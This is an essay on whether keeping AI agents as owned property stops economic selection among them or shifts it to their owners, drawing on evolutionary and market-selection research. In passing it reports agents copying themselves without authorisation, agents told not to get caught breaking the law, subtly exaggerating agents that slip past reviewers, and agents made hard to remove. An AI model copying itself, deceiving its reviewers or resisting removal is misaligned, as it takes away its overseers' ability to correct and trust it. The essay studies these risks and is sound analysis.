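# Does keeping AI agents as property stop economic selection or move it to their owners?

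## What it means for an AI agent to be owned, and what economic selection is

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built on a large language model, that uses tools or money to work through a task in many steps. It might place orders, write software or pay contractors. The law treats it as a thing that a person or firm owns, and its earnings go to the owner. Researchers disagree about how this arrangement affects competition in an economy where agents do much of the work. Some hope that agents without property cannot grow rich and so cannot come to dominate the economy that way. Others expect the same competition to continue through their owners.

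Suppose two rival firms each start with $100 million and hand most of their business to their own AI agents, which trade, hire and invest. The agents are not allowed to own anything, so all gains go to the firms. The dividend firm tells its agent to pay shareholders well and keep a large reserve, and its capital grows at 5% a year. The reinvesting firm tells its agent to reinvest nearly everything, and its capital grows at 7%. After fifty years the dividend firm has about $1.15 billion and the reinvesting firm about $2.95 billion, or 72% of their combined capital. Both agents still own nothing, but the instruction to reinvest nearly everything, which governed half the capital at the start, now governs nearly three quarters of it. If the reinvesting firm's agent also had a tendency of its own, towards risk or expansion, that tendency now directs much more hiring and trading than it did at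 the start.

### Economic selection

Economic selection occurs when traits become more common because those who have them gain resources faster than others. A trait can be a savings habit, a line in an agent's instructions or a disposition a model learned in training. A trait becomes more common when those who have it direct a larger share of resources, even if the number of firms or agents with the trait does not rise.

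The process needs three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection in 1970. The members of a population must differ in the trait (variation), the trait must last or pass to successors (persistence), and those who have more of it must grow at a different rate. A little algebra shows how they combine. Give each owner a share of total wealth, a net growth rate *g* (the rate at which its wealth grows after spending, taxes and losses) and a number *z* for the trait, say the fraction of profit that it reinvests. An owner's share rises when its *g* beats the average and falls when it lags. Multiply each owner's change in share by its *z*, add up the results, and for modest growth rates the wealth-weighted average of the trait moves like this:

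change in average *z* per year = Cov(*z*, *g*)

Cov is the covariance, weighted by wealth. It is positive when owners with more of the trait tend to grow faster. Biologists use a more general version of this formula, the Price equation. With *z* set at 1 for the reinvesting firm and 0 for the dividend firm, the covariance starts at half a percentage point a year. It is zero if the firms behave alike or if growth is unrelated to the trait. The formula also assumes that the trait persists, because it holds *z* fixed for each owner. If every new chief executive of the reinvesting firm dropped the old instruction, one decade's gain would not carry over to the next.

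Economic selection does not require biological reproduction. No firm has to die, and a firm that doubles its capital counts for as much as one that founds an identical second firm. Nor does anybody in the market need to understand what is happening. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small experiment. Each run had twenty agents, all using the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differing only in their system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes every task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem and received 100 units of currency. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another charged them one unit for every token (a fragment of a word) they wrote. Agents with a negative balance were removed, and each was replaced by an agent with a reworded copy of the prompt of one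 of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned the payment rule, got no feedback and had no memory.

Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% where errors cost money and fell from 37% to 10% where tokens cost money. The second market put no price on accuracy, but selecting for agents that wrote less also lowered accuracy because those agents did less working-out. In a control version, the researchers removed agents at random, and accuracy drifted from 38% to 67%. That change was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it suggests that some of the rise to 94% may have come from the rewording itself. The fall to 10% went against that drift, so it is clearer evidence of selection.

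The balances in this experiment were entries in the researchers' records. No agent legally owned its balance, but selection still worked because a rule tied balances to copying. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a similar link in a system of cooperating agents, where those that helped to earn rewards accumulated wealth, survived longer and more often became the starting point for new variants. In both cases, researchers wrote the rule. Outside the laboratory, an owner's decision about which agent to run again would have to replace that rule.

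Deliberate design differs from selection, though the two mix. A developer who wants a cautious agent and trains one has designed it. If cautious agents then disappear because the firms using them fall behind, that is selection, and it can happen even if nobody wanted it. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a related distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria of success and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Design can also speed up selection. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarising their work, notes that AI systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, whereas organisms must wait for useful mutations.

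Sceptics mainly emphasise the breeder's role. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper, argues that where humans plan intelligently, even a ruthless market need not favour selfish AI, though it grants that systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Ownership seems to settle who has control, since it makes the owner the breeder, but it does not determine the selection pressures. The dividend firm can keep breeding cautious agents indefinitely, but its share of the money will shrink.

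### Ownership, and who the owner is

Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of rights to use a thing, take the income from it, sell it, keep others away from it and destroy it. One person usually holds all of these rights over a hammer, but several parties may share them over an AI agent. The developer is the company that trains the model and holds its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The deployer is the firm or person that puts the model to work, often by renting access from the developer. The user is whoever gives the agent a particular task. If a bank rents a model so that its customers can have an agent move their savings, the bank is the deployer and the customers are the users. *Delegation Rights* (2026) stresses that an agent operating somebody's account on an online platform gets its authority from the account holder, not from any agreement of its own with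 the platform.

Companies today own the AI systems they create, so their leaders make essentially all the decisions about those systems, as Salib and Goldstein (2026) note in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. The company owns the system's labour, makes the contracts and keeps the proceeds; if a system refuses to work, the company can switch it off, train a more compliant replacement and delete the original, according to Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*.

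That description fits a developer running its own agents. If a deployer rents the model, the deployer would normally keep the trading profits and pay the developer a fee, while the developer could still alter or retire the model. It is therefore useful to define an agent's owner as the person or firm with the legal claim to its earnings. In the two-firm case, that means each firm, whoever built the model.

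The split limits what competition can select. If both firms rent the same model from the same developer, their instructions differ but the underlying trained dispositions do not, so competition between them can select only among instructions. Dispositions vary again if the firms use different developers or adapt the model themselves. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that firms can already fine-tune commercial models on their own data, or download open-weight models and modify them as they please. A deployer with its own copy of the weights holds something much closer to the whole bundle.

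An owner can also have a legal claim to an agent's earnings without fully controlling the agent. Slack is the gap between what the owner wants and what the agent does, when the owner cannot see the gap or cannot easily correct it. Hadfield and Koh trace slack to a problem economists know from employment, where no contract covers every contingency. No specification of an AI system's goals does either. An order such as "go make $1 million" leaves almost everything to the agent, and nobody can be sure what the agent is optimising. Residual control is the right to decide whatever contracts and instructions leave open, including whether to stop, retrain or withdraw the agent. An owner with extensive residual control on paper may still rarely use it if slack hides when it is needed.

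### The competing claims

One side holds that denying agents property blocks selection. An agent that keeps nothing cannot save, so it cannot compound a small advantage into a large fortune and buy the computing power to run more of its own kind. Beren (2024) argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that if AI systems can hold wealth and even 1% of value leaks to them in each round of growth, the human share shrinks geometrically. At that rate it would fall to half in about 69 rounds, and Beren thinks the real leakage in periods of rapid growth is far above 1%. Beren's remedy is to prevent AI populations that can replicate, transact and support themselves economically, and to bind agents strictly to human instructions. A ban on AI property is much narrower. It stops agents from supporting themselves out of their own funds, but owners can still copy the agents they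 choose and let them transact on the owners' behalf.

The opposing claim is that the ban moves selection to the owners. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell's essay about inequality once machines can do all work, provides the core economic argument. If capital no longer needs human labour, and neither strong redistribution nor shocks such as wars break up large fortunes, then nearly everything ends up with those among the initially wealthy who save the most and invest for long-run returns. At present, founders and early employees of new firms interrupt this process by making fortunes that the already wealthy do not wholly capture. Trammell expects the interruption to end when the entrepreneurs are themselves capital that passes from owner to heir. If so, keeping agents as property would strengthen selection among owners by removing a source of rivals.

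The essay is about people and their savings, however. Its argument extends to the values of AI agents only if the owners whose wealth grows fastest are those who delegate most to the agents best at growth, so that the agents' aims, or at least the aims in their instructions, spread along with the owners' wealth. This might not happen if every owner uses much the same agent, or if the agents best at making money are the most obedient ones.

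A third possibility is that selection acts on owners and agents together. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) sets out a theoretical framework for this using multi-level selection, in which groups can compete with each other while the members of each group also compete. It treats AI agents within firms as evolutionary units in their own right, subject to selection for predictive accuracy and profit. For instance, managers at the reinvesting firm might try ten versions of the agent and keep the two with the best quarterly figures, while the firm itself competes with the dividend firm for capital. Selection at the two levels can favor different versions. A version that is good at making its quarter look profitable could spread inside the firm while slowing the firm's growth, and how far it spread would depend on the slack.

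These positions overlap more than they first appear to. A ban could stop agents from accumulating their own wealth and still leave owners competing through them. The main disagreement is over whether this competition is strong enough, and affects the agents deeply enough, to shape future agents' goals.

That matters because whoever holds resources decides how they are used. If wealth flows for long enough to owners who want growth above all, less of it will go to leisure, charity, caution or anything else that slows growth. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose influence over the economy gradually, without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces the labour and thinking through which they exert it. Beren expects many people to live better than they do now even as their share of the economy falls towards zero.

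A July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, is about the old question of whether competition erodes values, applied to the period after AI reaches human level. It focuses on ways in which good values might be at an inherent disadvantage. The best reply is that owners with good values can be patient. An owner who cares about hospitals can invest as hard as any rival for fifty years and then build them, so competition selects for patience and doesn't change the final aim. This works only if the aim survives those fifty years, through changes of management and perhaps of generation, and if the agents that build up the fortune don't change what its holders want to do with it.

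## Which paths of selection a ban on AI property closes

Suppose a freight company uses an AI agent to book loads for its trucks, and the agent tends to take on new routes before checking whether the old ones are profitable. If this habit makes money, it can become more common among AI agents in at least four ways. The agent could fund itself by keeping its earnings and renting computers to run more copies of itself. The company could spend the earnings on more trucks and have the same agent book their loads. Other freight companies could hear of the results and buy the same model, which would encourage its developer to make the next one similar. Or the developer could train a new model on records of the successful jobs, which would include the habit.

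A ban on AI property directly closes only self-funding. Everything else runs on money, models and records that already belong to people and firms.

| Path | What spreads | Who decides | Effect of a ban on AI property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-funding | The whole agent, with its model, instructions and memory | The agent | Closes the path, as far as the authorities can enforce the ban |
| Reinvestment by the owner | The instructions, the choice of model and any fine-tuning | The owner | None, because the owner already holds the earnings |
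| Choice by customers | The model, and later its design features | Customers, and the developers who want their business | None, because customers pay the developer |
| Training on past successes | Recorded behaviour, designs and training methods | The developer | None, because the developer needs only data and models that firms control |

### How the paths work

When an agent funds itself, a habit that leads it to run more copies of itself can spread even if no human wants it to. A ban on AI property removes the legal basis for agents funding themselves. No bank could open an account in the agent's name, no court would enforce its contracts, and a cloud company would need a person or firm to bill.

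The ban cannot physically stop an agent from stealing computing time, though. In *Reply to Boudry*, a response to the philosopher Maarten Boudry, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite one paper in which AI systems replicated without an explicit prompt, and another in which language models exploited security weaknesses to copy themselves without authorisation. They add that evolution did not produce this ability, but they think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Preventing such copying is a job for computer security, regardless of property law.

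An owner can also give an agent, in practice, the control that the law denies it. If the freight company gives its agent a standing budget, lets it spend the money on more copies of itself and never checks the results, the company still owns everything, but the agent again decides what to copy.

Reinvestment by the owner can spread the habit without anyone deciding to spread it. If a company doubles its fleet and changes nothing else, its agent books twice as many loads with the same habit. Whatever the company leaves unchanged spreads as its capital grows, as the reinvesting firm's instruction did.

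When customers choose among models, each sale spreads the chosen model immediately, because the developer runs another copy. The revenue also influences what that developer and its rivals build next. *The Selfish Machine* finds all of Lewontin's conditions in ordinary product markets: products vary, new ones descend from old ones, and buyers' preferences largely decide which lines continue.

Developers also borrow from one another, much as bacteria pick up genes from unrelated bacteria. *The Selfish Machine* counts this against a Darwinian account of AI, arguing that natural selection weakens when lineages mix. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, an explainer on the work of Müller and colleagues, presents the same process as a way to evolve faster. Bacteria can acquire antibiotic resistance by copying genes that quite different lineages have already evolved, without waiting for the right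 mutation, and an AI system might find and incorporate useful code in a similar way. The second point matters more for the freight agent's habit, because borrowing lets a profitable habit reach developers who never had it, even if it also makes it harder to tell which developer's lineage is winning.

Training on past successes can pass a habit from an old model to a new one that has no other connection with it. A developer who starts from scratch still tends to reuse the data, designs and training environments that worked before. If the training data include records of the old model's profitable freight bookings, the new model may learn both to price well and to expand without checking, even though nobody chose to keep the second habit.

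In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry doubts that this kind of selection could give an AI system interests of its own. He quotes the technologist Eric Drexler, who points out that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and that whole systems do not face pressure to survive. Boudry argues that a model already in use has nothing at stake, because its future spread does not depend on how well it deceives anyone. This is a good reason to doubt that training on past successes will produce a survival instinct, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a habit will spread. The freight agent's successor may also take on unchecked routes, even though the freight agent gains nothing if it does.

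### The argument that competition among firms is enough

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that competition among companies and militaries will favour AI agents with undesirable traits. His first premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would restrain it. His second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. His argument does not require agents to own property.

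Hendrycks counts an agent's behavior as selfish if it spreads the agent's own information, such as its design, at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. By this definition, an AI system that takes over a task and leaves a person without a job is often behaving selfishly. The broad definition makes his conclusion easier to reach, but also less alarming than the word "selfish" suggests, because a perfectly obedient agent could meet the definition.

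He describes a possible process in which companies adopt agents because they are cheaper and more reliable than people, and each company adapts its agents to its own goals and limits. A careful company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has every option the careful company's agent has and more, so it will generally do better. People check the agents' work closely at first, but after months without a correction they drop the checks to save money. The agents get broader tasks, access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to make these changes lose out to those that make them.

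Some traits could spread through this process without any company asking for them. If one agent is easy to switch off and another is so involved in an office's daily operations that removing it would be a nuisance, the office is more likely to keep the second. Customers may also adopt an agent that only appears useful, especially when it has more information about the task than they do and they can't check its answers.

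In this story, the company owns the bank accounts and the agent merely has access to them. The agent's authority over staff and other systems also belongs to the company. If Hendrycks is right about the pressures, a ban on AI property would leave nearly all of them in place. But it is doubtful that looser limits generally increase profits. An agent that will break the law has more options, but customers may avoid the company that uses it, and a court may fine the company more than the agent earned. Hendrycks allows for this when he describes the successful agent as one that risks getting caught only if the fines do not exceed the profits. How often that happens depends on the law and its enforcement as much as on competition.

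### Selection by breeders

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and his fellow philosopher Simon Friederich respond to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they consider those conditions a bare minimum from which we can infer little about which traits will win. Dogs meet the conditions because they vary in temperament and pass it on to their puppies, and because people kill dogs that attack humans or at least prevent them from breeding. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich argue that selfishness is the typical product of blind selection, in which nobody chooses with foresight.

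Boudry and Friederich borrow their test for domestication from biology. A population is domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and it goes feral if it escapes that control. House cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems counted as domesticated when Boudry and Friederich wrote, since people decided which systems to develop, approve and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. They expected developers to weed out systems that showed signs of deceit or of seeking dominance.

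A domesticated system is not necessarily safe, because its traits depend on what its breeders want. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army might breed AI systems for lethality while keeping full control over which ones it copies.

If Boudry and Friederich are right, who controls reproduction matters more than whether selection occurs. This gives the ban on AI property a stronger rationale than keeping agents poor. An agent that could pay for its own copies could reproduce without a human, and Boudry and Friederich share Hendrycks's worry when reproduction is unsupervised. The ban helps keep decisions about copying with owners, though owners may still copy whichever agents are profitable.

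### What breeders can see

Breeders can select only for traits they notice. *The Selfish Machine* quotes Darwin's remark in *On the Origin of Species* that people can act only on external and visible traits, while nature also acts on every internal organ. An owner choosing between two freight agents sees profits, complaints and perhaps a sample of the agents' decisions. The agents' other traits spread without the owner examining them.

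Müller and colleagues think the comparison with domestication fails here. Their paper, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, is about "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In passages quoted in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they object that farmers bred animals and plants for traits like fur colour or the taste of milk, which had no bearing on whether the farmers stayed in control. Developers, they argue, select AI systems for cognitive ability, and humans can control other species because they have more of it. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release on the paper, adds that an organism can do harm without superior intelligence, as the rabies virus does when it manipulates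 its mammalian hosts.

Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess computers for playing strength for decades, and although these computers now far outplay every grandmaster, they are no harder to control. He is right that ability does not bring a wish for control with it. But chess is an unusual case because a stronger chess program gets better only at chess. A company that selects agents for running a business selects for planning, persuasion and finding money, and an agent could use the same skills to avoid correction if it ever had a reason to. The chess example addresses only whether an agent would have a motive to avoid correction, so it answers only part of the objection from Müller and colleagues, whose point is about the means to do so.

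They disagree about deception for a similar reason. Boudry argues that deceptive behaviour lowers a model's chances of spreading, because AI companies respond by retraining the model and selecting against the behaviour in later releases. Müller and colleagues compare imperfect control to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria and so favour the resistant ones. Both could be right. Suppose 50 agents exaggerate their results crudely and another 50 do so subtly. A reviewer catches 80% of the crude ones and 10% of the subtle ones, and the owner withdraws every agent caught. That leaves 10 crude exaggerators and 45 subtle ones. The total has fallen from 100 to 55, as Boudry would expect, but the subtle ones now make up 82% of it instead of half. If the owner then replaces the missing agents with copies of the survivors, the next review will catch far fewer.

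Boudry and Friederich partly answer this by pointing out that an agent which hides selfish aims from its breeders must already have them, so deception cannot explain where selfishness came from. Evolution could explain it only if each generation became slightly more selfish without ever provoking an effective response from the designers, and Boudry and Friederich see no compelling reason to expect that. However, exaggeration can spread among agents without hidden aims if some exaggerate less obviously than others and the owner rewards good-looking results.

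Even a careful owner may miss a rare failure. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues say that people will inevitably have to evaluate complex AI systems "phenotypically", by watching what they do, and that this limits how well anyone can test for rare catastrophes. If an agent fails disastrously once in 10,000 tasks, a tester who tries 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If companies then use the agent for a million tasks a day, they can expect about a hundred disasters daily.

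Boudry concedes that the problem is probably real and "not without risk", but notes that breeders worked this way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That history is only mildly reassuring. *The Selfish Machine* itself mentions potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. A flawed model could do wider damage than a farmer's lost crop, because a developer can run it for every customer at once.

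### When the breeders compete

Müller and colleagues object, in another passage that Boudry quotes, that the comparison with domestication presumes centralised control. When developers publish a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify it, and many people then influence which versions succeed. Even if the developer selects for docility, a social media platform may later select for engagement or for the ability to get past filters, and the market may reward an early release over a safe one.

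Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people produced medieval crops and most dog breeds through their own choices, often without thinking about it and without a central programme, and dogs diverged in many directions. He argues that having diverse breeders makes AI systems less likely to all converge on one type, such as a selfish and dominant one.

This works for dogs partly because breeders with different tastes can coexist. Someone who breeds lapdogs does not usually lose their kennel because someone else breeds greyhounds. But freight companies compete for the same contracts, so a company that insists on a cautious agent can lose ground, as the dividend firm did, even if no manager in the industry changes their mind. Different tastes among owners protect a trait only where the market has room for the owners who prefer it. Hospitals, banks and toy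 makers will probably go on wanting different agents, but a trait that helps owners grow in all of those markets could spread through all of them.

Even competing breeders share an interest in obedient agents, because a company gains nothing from an agent that diverts its money or ignores its orders. Boudry similarly argues in *The Selfish Machine* that even hostile governments want weapons that attack the chosen target rather than their makers. Domestication therefore gives a good reason to expect that competition among owners will not by itself produce agents hostile to them, at least where owners can spot the hostility.

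A ban on AI property offers much less protection against traits that profit the owner at other people's expense. Boudry accepts that people may breed AI systems to be addictive or aggressive, and compares this to tobacco companies designing cigarettes for maximum appeal. He attributes such harm to human intentions rather than to blind evolution. That distinction helps decide whom to blame, but an addictive system spreads either way. Growth orientation is another such trait. Economic selection may favour an agent that obeys every instruction from an owner who wants to expand, even though such an agent is thoroughly domesticated.

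Boudry and Friederich's best evidence that markets can reward restraint comes from other technologies. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer, because passengers want safe flights and regulators insist on them. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards. Boudry and Friederich argue that competition has this effect only when the selection pressures come from things like consumer preferences for safety, strict regulation and liability laws.

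The condition is easier to meet in aviation than it would be for an agent that pursues growth too strongly. Airline passengers bear the risk themselves, and crashes are obvious. The agent, by contrast, may please its owner for decades without causing any single accident that an investigator could examine, while people who never chose it bear most of the harm. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI's wide range of uses and its opacity may make it harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors. Their examples show that competition can be compatible with safety, but ownership alone would not have made those industries safe, because people outside the competing firms set much of the standard.

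The remedy Müller and colleagues propose goes well beyond a ban on AI property. They want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under centralised human control, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research describes as "absolute and complete". A freight company that doubled the number of agents it ran would comply with the property ban, but under centralised control it might first need permission. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeding and open ecosystems useful but hard to govern without measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine both a model and the system around it. Regulators would need an assessment like this to decide when a company's copying of its own successful agents is no longer routine business.

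## How selection works among owners

A ban on AI property leaves owners free to grow at different rates, and an owner's share of total wealth rises when its net growth rate *g* beats the wealth-weighted average *G*. After a year

new share = old share × (1 + *g*) / (1 + *G*)

Better agents are only one way to raise *g*. Spending less is another.

Take two owners with equally good agents, each earning 8% a year. The large owner holds 90% of their combined wealth and spends 4% of its wealth every year. The thrifty owner holds the other 10% and spends 1%. They therefore grow at 4% and 7%, the average is 4.3%, and the thrifty owner's share rises from 10% to 10.26% in the first year. The large owner starts out nine times as rich, and the thrifty owner gains on it by a factor of 1.07/1.04 each year, so they draw level after

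ln 9 / (ln 1.07 − ln 1.04) ≈ 77 years

After another 77 years, the thrifty owner has 90%.

An AI boom would not necessarily speed this up. If both owners earned 80% a year and still spent 4% and 1% of their wealth, they would grow at 76% and 79% and have equal wealth after about 130 years. The speed depends on the difference between the natural logarithms of 1 + *g* for the two owners. That difference shrinks from 0.028 at an 8% return to 0.017 at 80%, because a three-point gap in growth matters less when wealth nearly doubles every year. But people often spend more when their income rises. At an 8% return, the large owner spends half its income and the thrifty owner an eighth. If they kept to those fractions at an 80% return, they would grow at 40% and 70% and have equal wealth in about 11 years.

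### Owners who change their habits

So far each owner's habits have stayed fixed. The full Price equation adds a term for owners who change:

change in average *z* = Cov(*z*, *g*) / (1 + *G*) + average change in *z* within owners

The last average weights owners by their wealth at the end of the year. Let *z* be the fraction of an owner's business run under an instruction to reinvest nearly everything, which is 1 for the thrifty owner and 0 for the large one. Selection raises the average of *z* by 0.26 percentage points in the first year. If the large owner also tries the thrifty owner's instruction on 1% of its business, that adds another 0.90 points, more than three times as much as selection. If owners copy each other, an instruction to pursue growth can therefore spread much faster than wealth shifts between owners.

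Changes within owners can also undo selection among them. Suppose that every year new managers at the thrifty owner switch 1% of its wealth to the large owner's spending habits. The thrifty share of all wealth then stops growing at about 64%. If the managers switch more than 2.8% a year, thrift eventually dies out, even though the wealth under thrifty management still earns more than is spent from it and grows faster than the rest before each switch.

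### Why economists expect patient owners to win

The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that if some families care less than others about the future, society will eventually split into a thrifty class that owns everything and an improvident class that lives at subsistence level. The economist Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. In his model, each household has a discount rate, which is the lowest interest rate that will persuade it to put off spending. As households save, capital becomes plentiful and the interest rate falls. If the most patient household has a discount rate of 3% and everyone else has one of 5%, the others start to run down their savings once the interest rate drops below 5%. The patient household keeps saving until the rate reaches 3%, by which time it owns all the capital. Because Becker does not let households borrow against future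 earnings, the others still have their wages to live on, but they would have no wages in an economy where AI does all the work.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Brian Albrecht objects to Trammell's forecast of ever-growing inequality. He points out that capital can accumulate without limit only if its return always exceeds depreciation plus the compensation savers require for waiting, and he considers that an extreme assumption. It may well be, but selection among owners does not depend on it. In Becker's model, accumulation stops and the most patient household still ends up with all the capital.

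Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that selection can favour profitable firms even if none of them plan ahead. In an uncertain world, nobody can know which choice will maximise profit, but the firms that happen to make profits survive and expand, and others imitate them. An economist could therefore predict which sorts of firm would become common without assuming that any manager had worked out the right policy. By the same reasoning, an owner who picks a growth-seeking AI agent by accident gains as much from it as one who picks it on purpose.

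Economists later applied the same idea to beliefs. If one trader expects a stock to rise and another correctly expects it to fall, their bets tend to move money to the second. In 2006, Lawrence Blume and David Easley worked out when this would leave only traders with accurate beliefs. They assumed that traders live forever and that markets are complete, meaning people can bet on or insure against every possible outcome. If all traders are equally patient and one of them learns from evidence by Bayes' rule, starting from a set of possibilities that includes the truth, everyone who survives ends up with correct beliefs.

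When traders differ in patience as well, the two traits can offset each other. In the simplest version of Blume and Easley's model, a trader's long-run prospects depend on

ln β − *I*

where β is the weight the trader gives to next year relative to this year, and *I* measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the true probabilities. The traders with the highest score survive. Suppose an event really has a 50% chance. An accurate trader with a β of 0.96 scores −0.041. A trader who wrongly puts the chance at 60% loses 0.020 for the mistake, but with a β of 0.99 scores −0.030. The mistaken trader drives out the accurate one by saving more.

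Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, lets traders differ in many more ways, including their risk aversion, their confidence in public information and how much they compare their consumption with other people's. He finds that a single trader survives in the long run, but that trader need not have the best version of every trait. In a growing economy, less risk-averse traders have an advantage. A trader who wrongly dismisses a useful signal as noise can outlast one who correctly sees it as informative but trusts it too much.

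These results make it hard to predict which owners would do best in an economy full of AI agents. Even if economic selection favours growth, a winning owner may have mistaken beliefs or unrelated habits, as long as its other traits make up for them.

### When selection fails

Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, show that using a good agent may not be enough for an owner to keep its place in the market. They study algorithms that computer scientists design to have low regret. A trader's regret is how far its growth in log wealth falls short of that of the best fixed investment rule in hindsight. For a good algorithm, total regret rises only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so average regret per round goes to zero.

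Easley and colleagues prove that a trader keeps a share of the market in the long run only if its total regret, meaning its shortfall from the best strategy, never exceeds any competitor's by more than some fixed amount. This is stricter than the usual standard in computer science, which only requires average regret per round to shrink toward zero. Suppose two traders start with equal wealth, and after *T* rounds one has fallen behind by ln *T* in log wealth. It then has 1/*T* as much money as its rival, or a hundredth as much after 100 rounds. As the rounds continue, its share of the market goes to zero even though its performance per round is almost perfect.

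The same paper shows that a Bayesian trader drives out the low-regret algorithm if it considers the true model possible from the outset. The trader loses to that algorithm if its list of possible models leaves out the truth, or if it makes even tiny random errors whenever it updates. An agent that wins in a stable market could therefore lose in one whose rules keep changing.

Incomplete markets can also protect people with bad judgement. An accurate trader cannot take money from someone who overestimates the chance of a flood if nobody offers a way to bet on floods. A person who is too optimistic about future returns may also save more, so their wealth may grow faster than that of somebody with a realistic view.

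Finite lives cause a different problem. Bouchaud and Farmer (2020), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality*, model people who bet on whether public opinion will turn out optimistic or pessimistic. The true chance of optimism is the average of everyone's beliefs. When people live forever, almost all disagreement disappears within 75 rounds in simulations with half a million people. In the main version, people occasionally die, and disagreement never ends because the newcomers who replace them arrive with random beliefs and ignore what happened before they were born.

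In Bouchaud and Farmer's model market, wealth becomes very unequal even though everyone receives the same income. Prices reflect beliefs weighted by wealth, while the truth depends on the unweighted average of beliefs, and people who happen to be on the right side of the difference get rich for a while. Bouchaud and Farmer conclude that this market does not favour people with accurate beliefs. Because luck can also produce great inequality, such inequality is weak evidence of selection for any particular trait.

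AI agents could make a firm more or less like Blume and Easley's immortal traders. It would be more like them if it kept its agents' records and instructions for centuries, and less like them if it kept bringing in newcomers by replacing its agents every few months with models that have no information about its history.

Luck also slows selection between any two owners. Suppose the returns of the large owner and the thrifty owner vary independently from year to year, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points in log terms. If their average log growth rates stay the same, each is still equally likely to be ahead after 77 years, but there is about a one-in-three chance that one is then more than six times as rich as the other. Among thousands of owners, much of this luck averages out and the effect of thrift becomes clearer.

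### If every owner has the same adviser

Good AI might end competition among owners by making everyone an equally good investor, an argument Scott Alexander discusses in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. Once AI does all the work, including founding companies, nobody can get ahead by working. If everyone also has access to about equally good AI investment advice, everyone earns the same return, and each person's share of total wealth stays what it was at the transition.

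Equal returns prevent selection among owners only if owners also spend the same share of their wealth, and large and thrifty owners spend a smaller share than others. Alexander gives a more extreme example. Suppose everybody receives a basic income of $50,000 a year, and investments grow a thousandfold in the first year. Someone who invests half of the money has $25 million at the start of the second year, while a friend who spent it all has only the next $50,000. With equal returns, owners are still selected for thrift, though not for investment skill.

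Owners can also ask the same adviser for different levels of risk. Suppose a repeated bet doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it 40% of the time. An owner who stakes 20% of its wealth each time grows by about 2% a round in the long run. One who stakes 40% has twice the expected gain on each bet but slowly loses wealth, because the wins don't make up for the larger losses. The 20% stake follows the Kelly rule, which maximises long-run log growth. Trammell notes that if everyone saves the same fraction and has the same opportunities, owners who invest in roughly this way will almost certainly end up with nearly everything, given enough time. Economic selection of this kind therefore favours risk-taking only up to the point where more risk lowers long-run growth.

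Owners would probably also earn unequal returns. Some investments have high fixed costs, and only large investors find the research worth paying for. Trammell reports that private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today, and ordinary savers mostly cannot buy shares in them. He links the increase to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value. AI might reverse it by making such firms easier to value or by pooling small savings cheaply. Otherwise, the quality of the advice owners get would depend only on their budget, and those with bigger budgets would get better advice and better investments.

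### Growing now and spending later

Owners can increase their influence even if they don't value growth itself. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers the idea that for any strategy an AI with bad aims could use to influence the distant future, a group of humans of similar size could copy, or "steal", the strategy and gain about as much influence. This influence must be flexible, like money, so that its holders can decide later how to use it.

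In a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, Joe Carlsmith compares a utilitarian with a machine that wants only paperclips. The utilitarian does everything the machine does until the end, then makes happy lives instead of paperclips. Until then they grow equally fast, so economic selection doesn't favor either one's final aim.

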